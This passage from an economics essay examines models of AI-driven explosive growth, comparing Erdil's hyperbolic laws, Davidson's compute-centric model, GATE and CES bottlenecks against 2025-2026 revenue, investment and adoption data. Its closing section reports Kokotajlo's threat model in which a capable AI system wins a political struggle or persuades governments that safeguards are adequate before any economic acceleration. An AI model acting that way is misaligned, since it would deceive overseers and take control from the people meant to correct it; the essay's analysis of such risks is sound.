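The quantity $x$ is meant to represent what AI can produce, but Erdil measures it by AI companies' revenue, which can change by a different amount. If a company halves its price and its customers use twice as much, output doubles but revenue stays the same. Most of the hundreds of millions of people who use AI every day pay nothing, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, so revenue leaves out much of the value they get from it. Revenue can also overstate AI's contribution to world output. A firm that replaces a $100 software subscription with a $100 AI subscription adds to AI revenue without increasing world output.

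Revenue estimates also depend on accounting rules. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was $50 billion a year by its own method and about $70 billion by Anthropic's, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). When a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales.

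The most serious difficulty in estimating $r$ is that revenue rises for two reasons. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, distinguish progress (better models) from diffusion (wider use of existing models). They think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. In the equation, $dx/dt$ is meant to be the improvement that this year's spending buys, so it should exclude revenue from customers who have only now discovered last year's model. Revenue can also understate improvement. OpenAI's revenue was the same at the end of November 2026 as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Taken literally, the equation would imply that two months of very heavy spending had not improved OpenAI's systems at all.

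### The same estimate with figures for 2025 and 2026

Revenue and investment are now far larger than in 2021, which makes it possible to repeat Erdil's calculation. By You and Bye's figures, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled in 2025, rising by about $23 billion to $30 billion. By late November 2026 it was about $131 billion, based on EconoTimes' figure of $50 billion for OpenAI and Parekh's figure of $81 billion for Anthropic. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $17 billion in that quarter, which is roughly in line with Parekh's figure. Combined annualized revenue has therefore risen by about $100 billion so far in 2026.

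The best available figure for investment is capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their planned spending for 2026 at $720 to $740 billion. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before, which implies a yearly rate of about $460 billion in the third quarter of 2025. These totals include spending on Amazon's warehouses and on data centres that run existing models for customers instead of improving them, but exclude researchers' pay and other companies' spending.

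The next table uses world output of $120 trillion for the new estimates and keeps $B$ at 0.5. The row that pairs the 2026 gain with 2025 investment is closest to Erdil's method, since he compared 2021 spending with the rise in revenue from 2021 to 2022. The last row assumes only a quarter of the capital spending goes towards better AI.

| Figures used | Revenue gain | Investment | $r$ | Time to singularity, $x_0 = 1$ | Time to singularity, $x_0 = 0.067$ |
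|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's, for 2021 | $10 billion | $100 billion | 3 | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 2025 | $23 billion | $460 billion | 0.8 | 2.5 years | 9.5 years |
| 2026 | $100 billion | $730 billion | 1.8 | 14 months | 4.4 years |
| 2026 gain, 2025 investment | $100 billion | $460 billion | 3.5 | 7 months | 2.2 years |
| 2026, a quarter of investment | $100 billion | $180 billion | 14 | 7 weeks | 6.5 months |

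The new values of $r$ run from 0.8 to 14, and Erdil's value of 3 is well inside that range. The range could easily be wider. You and Bye, citing the research group Exponential View, put total revenue from generative AI at nearly $200 billion a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic earn only about half of it. If the rest of the market has grown as fast, all the new values of $r$ double and the waiting times halve.

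We can also use these figures to check the exponent. If $B$ were 0.5, a dollar of investment should achieve more as total investment rises. AI investment is now about six times as large a share of world output as it was in 2021, so the 10 cents of extra revenue per dollar should have become about 25. For OpenAI and Anthropic alone, the actual figure was 5 cents in 2025 and 14 cents in 2026, and the rise from 10 to 14 implies a $B$ of just under 0.2. For the whole market, on the assumption above, it was 27 cents in 2026, which implies a $B$ of nearly 0.6. The comparison is crude because the 2021 figures cover a different set of companies and a different kind of investment. If all of world output went into improving AGI, the singularity would come about three months after AGI based on the 2026 figures for the whole market and a $B$ of 0.6, or 13 years after based on those for the two companies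 and a $B$ of 0.2.

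## Gradual automation and the threshold for runaway growth

All these waiting times start on the day AGI arrives, when Erdil's second law suddenly replaces his first. He didn't expect the change to be that sudden. AI will probably take over the work of improving AI bit by bit, and for this case the Metaculus essay has a third law that joins the other two:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,(f+x)^{\rho(1+B)}\,f^{(1-\rho)(1+B)}.$$

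As before, $x$ is the yearly output that AI can generate and $f$ is what people spend each year on improving it. The automation exponent $\rho$ is the weight of AI relative to human effort in producing further AI progress. The formula takes a weighted geometric average of the combined resources $f+x$ and the human resources $f$, then raises it to the power $1+B$. A geometric average multiplies the two amounts instead of adding them. If the combined resources are 100 times the human ones and $\rho$ is 0.5, the average is 10 times the human resources.

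At $\rho = 0$, the combined resources drop out and the law is $r f^{1+B}$, as it was before AGI. At $\rho = 1$, it is $r(x+f)^{1+B}$, the law after AGI. Erdil expects $\rho$ to rise gradually from 0 to 1.

### When growth becomes self-sustaining

Suppose that human spending stays constant. With $z = f+x$ for the combined resources, the law becomes

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \left[r f^{(1-\rho)(1+B)}\right] z^{\rho(1+B)}.$$

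For a given $\rho$ the bracket is a constant, so this is the plain hyperbolic law with a new scale exponent, $\rho(1+B) - 1$. It is above zero, and growth speeds up with size, if

$$\rho > \frac{1}{1+B}.$$

With $B = 0.5$, the threshold is two thirds. Below it, AI output keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls over time. Above it, AI's own contribution is enough to keep growth accelerating. In this model, the switch to accelerating growth therefore comes before AGI, which Erdil places at a $\rho$ of about 1. A lower $B$ moves the threshold closer to AGI. The threshold is 0.83 with $B = 0.2$, which seemed the better starting point for an economy that replaces workers with machines.

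Crossing the threshold would have little immediate effect, and growth would accelerate strongly only if $\rho$ kept rising. At the threshold, the combined resources grow at a rate of $r f^B$, which is 30% a year if $r$ is 3 and people spend 1% of today's world output on improving AI. If $\rho$ then stopped rising at 0.7, the new scale exponent would be only 0.05, and the singularity would still be 67 years away.

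Growth can also be very fast below the threshold if people keep increasing their spending. If $f$ grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of AI output eventually settles at

$$\frac{(1-\rho)(1+B)}{1-\rho(1+B)}$$

times that rate. With $B = 0.5$ this multiple is 1.5 when $\rho$ is 0, 3 when it is 0.5 and 6 when it is 0.6. Spending growth of 10% a year could therefore produce 60% growth in AI output without any runaway feedback. The difference is that this growth would fade if people stopped raising their spending.

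### A fast and a slow rise in automation

A numerical example shows how much the speed of automation matters. In one case $\rho$ rises linearly from 0 to 1 over 10 years, and in the other it takes 40. As before, $r$ is 3, $B$ is 0.5 and human spending stays at 1% of today's world output. AI output starts at zero, and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year.

| | $\rho$ rises over 10 years | $\rho$ rises over 40 years |
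|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ passes two thirds | year 6.7 | year 26.7 |
| AI output then, compared with today's world output | 4% | 63% |
| Growth of world output then | 4% a year | 9% a year |
| First one-year doubling of world output begins | year 9.5 | year 30.8 |
| Growth of world output over the preceding four years | 27% | 140% |
| Output becomes infinite | year 11.0 | year 34.2 |
| $\rho$ at that time | 1 | 0.85 |

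In the ten-year case, world growth is still only 4% when AI's feedback becomes self-sustaining, because AI output is such a small part of the economy. Output becomes infinite a year after AGI. In the forty-year case, output becomes infinite nearly six years before AGI, so AGI does not start the acceleration.

By Christiano's test, takeoff is fast in the ten-year case and slow in the forty-year case. With these parameters, the cutoff between fast and slow is a rise lasting a little over 30 years. Christiano's prediction therefore holds here only if automation is quite slow, although a different $r$ or growing human spending would change the cutoff.

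### Erdil's simulations and forecasts

Erdil's own, more elaborate simulations let human spending respond to AI's progress and used schedules for $\rho$ chosen to match various views about when AGI would arrive. He had too little data to estimate the schedule and called the exercise very imprecise.

For a wide range of settings, the acceleration was visible a year or two in advance, with world output typically growing by 30 to 70% in the year before the singularity. This acceleration is more sudden than on a plain hyperbola. With $B = 0.5$, output on a plain hyperbola quadruples between two years and one year before the singularity, while in the ten-year case above it grows by 24%.

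Erdil ended with three forecasts:

- a 95% chance that AGI has a big effect on economic growth years before the singularity
- a 75% chance that world output doubles in eight years before it doubles in two
- a 50% chance that it doubles in four years before it doubles in one

The 50% reflects simulations that gave slow takeoffs in some runs and fast ones in others, depending on how $\rho$ and human spending grew. The 75% is harder to justify because it relies on the finding that the eight-year test was easier to pass, and the forty-year case above gives the opposite result. In that case, output grows by 90% in the eight years before its first two-year doubling, so it narrowly fails the eight-year test, although it passes the four-year one. Human spending is constant there, so Erdil's result may depend on how he assumed spending would respond.

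### How human tasks can hold back AI research

Under the smooth law, enough AI can always make up for a shortage of people, which is questionable. With $\rho = 0.5$ and constant human spending, multiplying the combined resources by 10,000 makes AI progress a thousand times as fast, and there is no upper limit on the speed. In a real laboratory, a million automated programmers might achieve little if every experiment had to wait for the same few people to decide what to test.

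Economists usually represent such bottlenecks with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), $\sigma$. If AI work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, a laboratory uses about $\sigma$% more of it for each hour of human work. At $\sigma = 0$, the laboratory must use the two in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. At $\sigma = 1$, the CES function becomes a geometric average like the one in Erdil's law.

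Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this function to AI research. Suppose AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the research tasks and only people can do the rest. With $X$ for the amount of AI work and $L$ for the amount of human work, and provided AI work is plentiful enough to cover all the tasks it can do, research output $R$ follows from

$$\frac{1}{R^{\theta}} = \frac{\alpha^{1/\sigma}}{X^{\theta}} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma}}{L^{\theta}}, \qquad \theta = \frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}.$$

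If $\sigma$ is below 1, $\theta$ is positive, so the first term on the right shrinks to zero as AI work becomes unlimited. That leaves a ceiling on research output:

$$R_{\max} = L\,(1-\alpha)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}.$$

The next table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what the same people could do without AI.

| Share of tasks automated | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.67$ |
|---|---|---|---|
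| 20% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 4 | 8 |
| 80% | 10 | 25 | 125 |
| 90% | 27 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 720 | 10,000 | 1 million |

With $\sigma = 0.5$, automating the first half of the tasks makes research at most four times as fast, while going from 90% to 99% raises the ceiling a hundredfold. If AI took over another tenth of the tasks every year, the ceiling would be 4 times the original speed after five years, 25 times after eight and 100 times after nine. After ten years there would be no ceiling. Bottlenecks therefore delay the acceleration and also make it more abrupt. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* stresses the delay, since growth can't speed up much until machines do the vast majority of essential tasks. But the same argument also implies that a fast takeoff is more likely if AI does eventually take over the remaining tasks.

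Bottlenecks also undermine the two-thirds threshold. Under Erdil's law, growth runs away even if AI's weight stays at 0.7 forever. But with a CES function and a fixed number of researchers, growth can't run away if automation stops at 70%, or even at 99%.

### Runaway growth without full automation

Automation does not have to be complete, however, if the human share of tasks keeps shrinking fast enough. Tadepalli assumes that as AI technology $A$ improves, the share of tasks that only people can do falls in proportion to $A^{-\mu}$. The amount of work that each chip can do on the automated tasks rises in proportion to $A^{\eta}$. With fixed numbers of chips and researchers, AI progress then runs away if

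$$\lambda\eta > \beta \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda\mu > (1-\sigma)\beta,$$

where $\lambda$ is the returns to research effort and $\beta$ the rate at which ideas get harder to find, as in the Jones equation. The first condition is about efficiency. If it fails, automating more tasks only spreads the same chips more thinly. The second is about capability. If that fails, a growing population of AI researchers spends more and more of its time waiting for people.

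Tadepalli estimates the two ratios from recent data. An important source for capability is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's data that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. On the central estimates, efficiency progress is 1.07 times as fast as the first condition requires, and capability progress is 3.45 times as fast as the second requires. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that draw the inputs at random, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion.

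The strength of the bottleneck has little effect on whether an explosion occurs. The central estimate uses an elasticity of 0.61, but even if tasks could not substitute for each other at all, the capability ratio would be 1.35, still above 1. Learning the true elasticity would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 45% for learning the rate of efficiency progress. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

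The 60% figure is the weakest part of this argument. METR's tasks are all defined clearly enough to time and score. Work such as choosing a research direction is hard to define this way, and people may still be doing it long after AI can do all 96 tasks. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed to run experiments, which could become a bottleneck even with unlimited AI researchers.

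### Davidson's compute-centred model

Erdil had to guess how automation would rise. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, derives it from effective compute, which is the amount of computing in the largest AI training run multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can perform more tasks.

Davidson defines takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that training the second kind of AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, though he considers anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. The length of takeoff depends on how quickly the effective compute used in training can grow by this factor.

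At each step, his simulation works out how many tasks AI can do from the largest training run so far. AI and people then produce goods, better chips and better algorithms, with CES functions representing the bottlenecks. The extra output pays for more computing, which goes into a larger training run. People invest at ordinary rates until AI can automate about 6% of tasks. They then "wake up" to its potential, and investment grows much faster.

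Davidson's elasticity of about 0.67 gives the ceilings in the last column of the table. He splits the gain into two parts. If AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the output of every task as long as AI keeps up. Unlimited AI on its half of the tasks would then multiply total output by up to another four times, making the total gain up to eightfold. The full model adds tasks that only machines and equipment can do, so the gain is limited even after AGI. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI without any extra equipment would raise world output about sixfold.

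With his best-guess inputs, human investment alone would take about 12 years to cross the gap. Including AI's own contribution cuts this to 5 years. Across 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, the median is about 3 years, and the middle 80% of results run from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The model's online documentation, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives a median of 3.6 years.

World output speeds up well before the end of this process:

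| Years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Median doubling time of world output | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 170% |

On a smooth curve through these medians, output grows by roughly 85% in the four years before its first one-year doubling, just short of a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. This estimate is rough because the medians come from different simulations. Davidson also considers the growth rates too high, since his model lets companies deploy new AI without delay.

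The results depend most on how much computing AGI needs, and then on the size of the gap. Davidson's distribution for AGI's requirements had a median of about $10^{36}$ calculations with 2020 algorithms. When he replaced it with one centred on $10^{31}$, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. If AGI needs less computing, the gap can't be as wide, and there is more room to cross it quickly by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run.

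This contradicts Erdil's conclusion that a later AGI means a faster takeoff. Unlike Erdil's simulation, Davidson's model links AGI's arrival date to the difficulty of improving AI, because both depend on how much computing AGI requires. But if that requirement stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff slower and AGI earlier, because useful AI arrives sooner and helps to develop AGI.

### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is a similar simulation that focuses more on investment. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), both GATE and Davidson's model use Ajeya Cotra's method for estimating how much computing power AGI needs.

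*GATE* (2025) divides its model into three parts. In the first, investment in chips and research produces effective compute. In the second, the compute used for training determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute used to run the trained systems determines the number of "digital workers". In the third, these workers combine with people, machines and natural resources to produce output, some of which pays for more AI. The constant elasticity of substitution between labour tasks is about 0.61.

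Davidson sets the growth of investment by hand, but in GATE an imaginary planner chooses it, knowing what AI will be able to do and wanting to maximise people's consumption over time. Full automation would be worth so much that the planner starts spending on it immediately. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the model's ideal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, more than 50 times the yearly rate at which Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were investing in the third quarter of that year.

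With GATE's default settings, world growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated between 50% and 70%. This is consistent with the bottleneck argument, because the ceiling limits the level of output, while growth depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. With GATE's elasticity, automating 30% of tasks can multiply the combined work of people and AI by at most 2.5. The amount of work then grows by up to 20% a year if this automation takes five years, but by less than 5% a year if it takes twenty. GATE's early acceleration therefore depends on rapid automation, which depends on the planner's very large investment.

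Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the model with three optional features: investors are unsure how much work AI will be able to do, AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, and people who lose their jobs to AI never move to other tasks. With all three switched on, growth is still 12% a year at 40% automation and becomes explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho conclude that the result is robust to bottlenecks. However, investor uncertainty and uncaptured value together reduce initial AI investment only from 24% of world output to about 15%, so these runs don't test what happens when investment is close to its real level.

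They do not take the model's dates seriously themselves. Its default settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which they called extremely unlikely, and the IMF now forecasts 3.4% for that year. The model overstates growth by assuming that software can replace people at physical work without robots, but understates it by leaving out all technological progress outside AI.

Jones and Tonetti use the same kind of CES bottleneck as GATE but reach very different numbers. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), one of their results is that output is only 4% higher by 2040. Their elasticity of 0.3 explains part of the gap, since it lowers the maximum gain from automating 30% of tasks from 2.5-fold to 1.7-fold. The speed of automation probably explains more of it. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, machines improve at their historical pace, while GATE's planner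 spends a quarter of world output on replacing people as soon as possible.

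## Whether AGI is an event that could start the acceleration

If AI takes over work gradually, growth can speed up before AGI arrives. In Erdil's eight-month case, AGI arrives on a particular day and everything else follows from it. Anyone who expects the acceleration to start that way has to accept four claims:

1. There is a recognisable time at which AI becomes general.
2. AI can then replace people in most kinds of work.
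3. Companies and governments immediately put a large share of the world's resources into improving it.
4. World output rises soon afterwards.

Any of these could be false without ruling out an acceleration, though it might come later or more slowly.

### Whether AGI would have a date

In 2025, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued against such a date in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left the scientists who built it in no doubt that it worked. AGI, they argue, would give no such signal. When OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web and use software tools while it reasoned, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others who could try the same system saw a marginal improvement at best.

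One reason for such disagreements is that AI's abilities are very uneven, so a system might be able to read Shakespeare many years before it can make coffee in a stranger's home. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes proposed tests that include both tasks. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. The "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee.

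Definitions of AGI also measure different things, as the AI Snake Oil essay explains. OpenAI's 2018 definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, depends on how people use AI as well as on what it can do, so nobody can test for it in a laboratory. Some researchers care instead about how a system works inside, such as whether it understands causes, but this is hard to observe. Exam scores are easy to observe, but developers can raise them without making a system much more useful. The definition that suits growth models, based on replacing human labour, can't be tested in a laboratory either, so we might only be able to tell that a system met it years after its release.

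One response is to agree on a better test. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, describe a framework that put AI about halfway to AGI in October 2025, and they expected ordinary research and engineering to cover most of the remaining distance. Researchers could use such a score to date AGI, but the date would depend on which abilities the framework includes and how it weights them. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers still dispute what "intelligence" and "generality" mean.

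Growth doesn't depend on anyone recognising AGI, just as people lose their jobs in a recession before economists identify it, usually months after it began. In the growth models, growth depends on how much work AI does and whether its output leads to more and better AI. Some forecasters therefore prefer a different milestone, a population of AI systems that could sustain itself without people. This is closer to what the hyperbolic law requires, because machines and AI could then reproduce every input except natural resources.

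Kapoor and Narayanan concede that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, might be possible and might cause some sudden changes. They add that AGI could come long before or long after it. Their argument against using AGI as a starting date is convincing, but it doesn't settle whether growth will accelerate.

### Being able to do a job and being employed to do it

An AI system that can do a job doesn't necessarily replace the people who do it. In the AI Snake Oil essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI can't fully replace medical researchers, however capable it becomes, because society should not and will not let it run large experiments on people by itself. They think virtually every job has similar obstacles. That seems too strong, since few jobs involve anything as dangerous as a medical trial, but milder obstacles are common. For instance, some places ban legal advice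 from AI, and some customers prefer to deal with a person.

Testing also takes time. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how developers have to test a self-driving car on real roads to collect the failures it learns from. The public may be reluctant to be test subjects. More computing power helps only if simulation can replace some of the driving. Cost is another obstacle, because an AI worker that costs more than a person will replace very few people.

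So far, AI has replaced few workers. The US Census Bureau asked businesses between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The survey covers systems far short of AGI, so it is weak evidence about what AGI would do.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that common tests exaggerate how close AI is to replacing researchers. AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to verify, but they see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks. When they first evaluated whether AI agents can conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. This result is evidence about how far away AGI is, but it can't show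 that AGI would fail to replace researchers, because a system that couldn't do their work wouldn't be AGI.

There are two good replies to the wider objection. First, AI doesn't have to replace people everywhere to start a feedback loop. An AI company can use its own systems without persuading any other business to change, and AI already does a significant share of AI research. Second, people can remove many of the obstacles. Critics of fast-takeoff predictions often point out that clinical trials would still take years even if AI designed new drugs instantly. Kapoor and colleagues accept this but treat it as a problem to work on, and ask how to make trials faster, for example by simulating some of them on computers and reforming the institutions that regulate them.

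### Whether spending could jump

Erdil's median assumption is that people would spend 6.7% of world output on improving AI once AGI arrived. In today's economy that would be about $8 trillion a year, eleven times what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026, and more than a quarter of world investment. As Erdil recognised, such a sudden increase would mostly raise prices, because chip factories and power stations take years to build.

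Suppose that the supply of chips, power and skilled labour rises by 1% for every 1% increase in their price. If spending rises tenfold, prices rise by a factor of about 3.2, so the spending buys only about 3.2 times as much. In Erdil's model, with $B$ at 0.5, if AGI arrives at the 2022 level of resources, the singularity follows 17 years later. Ten times the resources would cut this to about five years, but 3.2 times would cut it only to about nine.

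In a McKinsey survey, about 20% of respondents said that operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). These are the costs of running existing systems, but developers need many of the same chips to train new ones.

But investors can start paying for the equipment before AGI arrives. The four companies' capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% higher than a year earlier, and at that pace it would reach $8 trillion a year in about four years. If suppliers had those four years to expand, much of the equipment could be in place before AGI arrived, and the world's resources wouldn't have to be redirected all at once. That pace would be hard to maintain, though, because companies would have to convince lenders and shareholders to pay for trillions of dollars of equipment before AGI existed. Some of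 the acceleration would also come before AGI, because intermediate systems would use the equipment too.

### How fast businesses adopt AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI's economic effects will take decades, as those of electricity and computing did. By 2026 they were describing AI as transformative, but Kapoor and colleagues still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how quickly it transforms society.

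Recent figures give some support to both sides. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, based on the Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of American businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculates that the share among firms with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7% over the six most recent surveys. Figures from before November 2025 are much lower because the Bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services, and now asks about any business function. Comparing the older figures with the newer ones would greatly exaggerate how fast adoption has grown.

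New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If AI continues along such a curve at the pace of the past year, 90% of American businesses will be using it by about 2033. This is a rough extrapolation from less than a year of data, but it suggests that basic adoption will take years rather than decades.

However, a business counts as a user even if only one employee asked a chatbot one question. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, based on a special Census survey, found that 57% of businesses using AI did so in three or fewer functions. As of August 2026, only 16% of American employees used AI daily at work, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. In a separate survey, reported in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist 2026), 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in May 2026,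 but for only 6.3% of all working hours.

The same survey estimated that AI saved time equal to 2.2% of working hours. If workers had used all the time saved as productively as the rest of their day, labour productivity would have risen by about 0.6 percentage points a year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. That gain is noticeable but far from explosive growth. The time savings are also very uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that the 9% of workers who save eight or more hours a week account for over half of all hours saved.

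Companies report less of an effect from AI than individuals do. In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same as a year earlier. Profit is an imperfect measure, since competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers, and workers can keep the time they save. But Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked nearly 6,000 executives in four countries directly about productivity, and nine in ten reported that AI had affected neither productivity nor employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

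AGI might spread faster than these systems have. Today, a business usually has to reorganise its work to benefit much from AI. Tinkoff and colleagues find that the few organisations with large gains tend to redesign their procedures instead of adding AI to the old ones. An AI that could learn a job as a new employee does would require less reorganisation and could help plan it. New companies staffed mostly by AI could also take customers from established firms that were slow to change.

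Kapoor and Narayanan are extremely sceptical that AI agents will become "drop-in replacements" for workers. If they are right, the AI they have in mind falls short of AGI as growth models use the term, and the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do. So slow adoption today is good evidence about the years before AGI but much weaker evidence about the years after it.

### What would prevent an acceleration and what would only slow it

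The objection most likely to rule out an acceleration altogether is that people might keep some essential work forever, because machines never become able to do it or society never allows them to. In Jones and Tonetti's model, even a small amount of such work eventually leads to near-stagnation. Safety tests, licences and legal bans have this effect only if they are permanent and cover work that nothing else can replace.

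Disagreement about how to define AGI changes the date people would give for it but doesn't affect output. If every business took exactly five years to adopt AGI, the resulting growth would follow the same path as with instant adoption, but five years later. AI workers that were too expensive at first would similarly delay growth without much changing its path, provided that their price fell for every kind of work at about the same time.

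Businesses adopt new technology at different times, which spreads the gain out. Davidson guessed that unlimited AGI, without any extra equipment, would raise world output about sixfold. The table shows the average growth rate if this gain arrives over different lengths of time while the economy also grows by its usual 3% a year.

| Time for the sixfold gain to arrive | Average yearly growth of world output |
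|---|---|
| 1 year | 520% |
| 3 years | 87% |
| 10 years | 23% |
| 30 years | 9% |

Spreading the gain over even ten years brings average growth below the 30% threshold for explosive growth, although the world eventually becomes just as rich. A shortage of chips or electricity also spreads the gain out, as long as the supply can eventually expand. So growth could still be three times as fast as it is now even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that adoption takes decades.

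These figures leave out any feedback from extra output to more and better AI, which would make growth higher than in the table and might keep it rising. Slow adoption would weaken this feedback because AI would produce less output to reinvest, but it would end the feedback only if AI were never adopted for the work needed to sustain it.

### Christiano's continuous view

Christiano expects an acceleration without any event to start it. In his view, AI speeds up research slightly at first, then more and more, until it does most of it. In an online discussion of takeoff, he guessed that human researchers alone would double the efficiency of AI about once a year. Once AI did most of the research, he expected efficiency to double perhaps every six months, and then to grow roughly hyperbolically, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

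If the first doubling in this last stage takes six months, the earlier formula for doubling times puts the hyperbola's singularity 1.7 years from the start of the stage with $B = 0.5$ and 3.9 years with $B = 0.2$. These figures are for the efficiency of AI, which could improve much faster than world output.

Christiano sees two easy ways to get hyperbolic growth. If machines can build more machines, a physical economy can grow exponentially without new technology as long as it has spare energy, and any technological progress from that growth makes it grow faster. Alternatively, returns to technology could be high enough to produce hyperbolic growth even without physical expansion. He regards the historical acceleration as further support. Readers who doubt the data from before 1700 may find this last reason less convincing, but the first two don't depend on those data.

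Gradual progress in AI can still produce a fast takeoff in output. Christiano thought that if takeoff turned out to be fast, AI companies would most likely still be only about 1% of the economy when it came. Suppose they start at that share and double their output every six months, while everything else grows by 3% a year. World output then grows by 6%, 14%, 42% and 113% over the next four years. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, because output rises by only about two thirds in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Yet the AI companies grow at the same rate throughout, and the acceleration doesn't start on any particular day. World growth jumps because a sector that began at 1% of the economy becomes larger than the rest of it.

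### The case for a sharper break

AI progress itself might also be less gradual than Christiano expects. Many tasks are complementary, meaning that each is of little use without the others. If a project has ten steps that each take a day and AI does nine of them almost instantly, the project still takes a day. Once AI can do the last step too, the project might take minutes. The ceilings in the CES model rose so steeply near full automation for the same reason.

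Software is also easy to copy. Raising and educating a new worker takes about twenty years, but once an AI system can do a job, its developer can run as many copies as the available chips allow. A company that had built large data centres for weaker AI could switch them to the new system very quickly. Investment made before AGI would then make the break sharper, because only the software would be missing.

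Neither argument shows that world output would jump. Accounting and construction will probably not lose their last human tasks in the same month, and the AI Snake Oil essay predicts that AI will become useful enough to automate most tasks at very different times in different industries. Sudden changes in separate industries can add up to fairly smooth growth in world output. New copies of an AI system also need chips that other systems could have used.

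A sharp break seems more plausible within a single field, and AI research is the most important candidate. Its tasks are more alike than those of the whole economy, a few companies control much of it, and most of the work happens on computers. A sudden acceleration there could reach the rest of the economy later and more gradually, so the takeoff in AI capability could have a fairly clear beginning even if the later takeoff in output does not.

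### Whether world output is the right thing to measure

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that GWP is a poor guide to both the timing and the speed of takeoff. He is mainly interested in the point at which people lose most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe, which he calls the point of no return. Better AI could lead to both the point of no return and faster growth, each after some delay, and either could come first.

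Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the loss of control might come before the economic acceleration. To speed up the world economy, AI probably has to be cheap, and companies have to design new products, build factories and overcome established competitors. One very capable system might be enough to win a political struggle, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. It might not have to fight anyone if it could persuade governments that existing safeguards were adequate.

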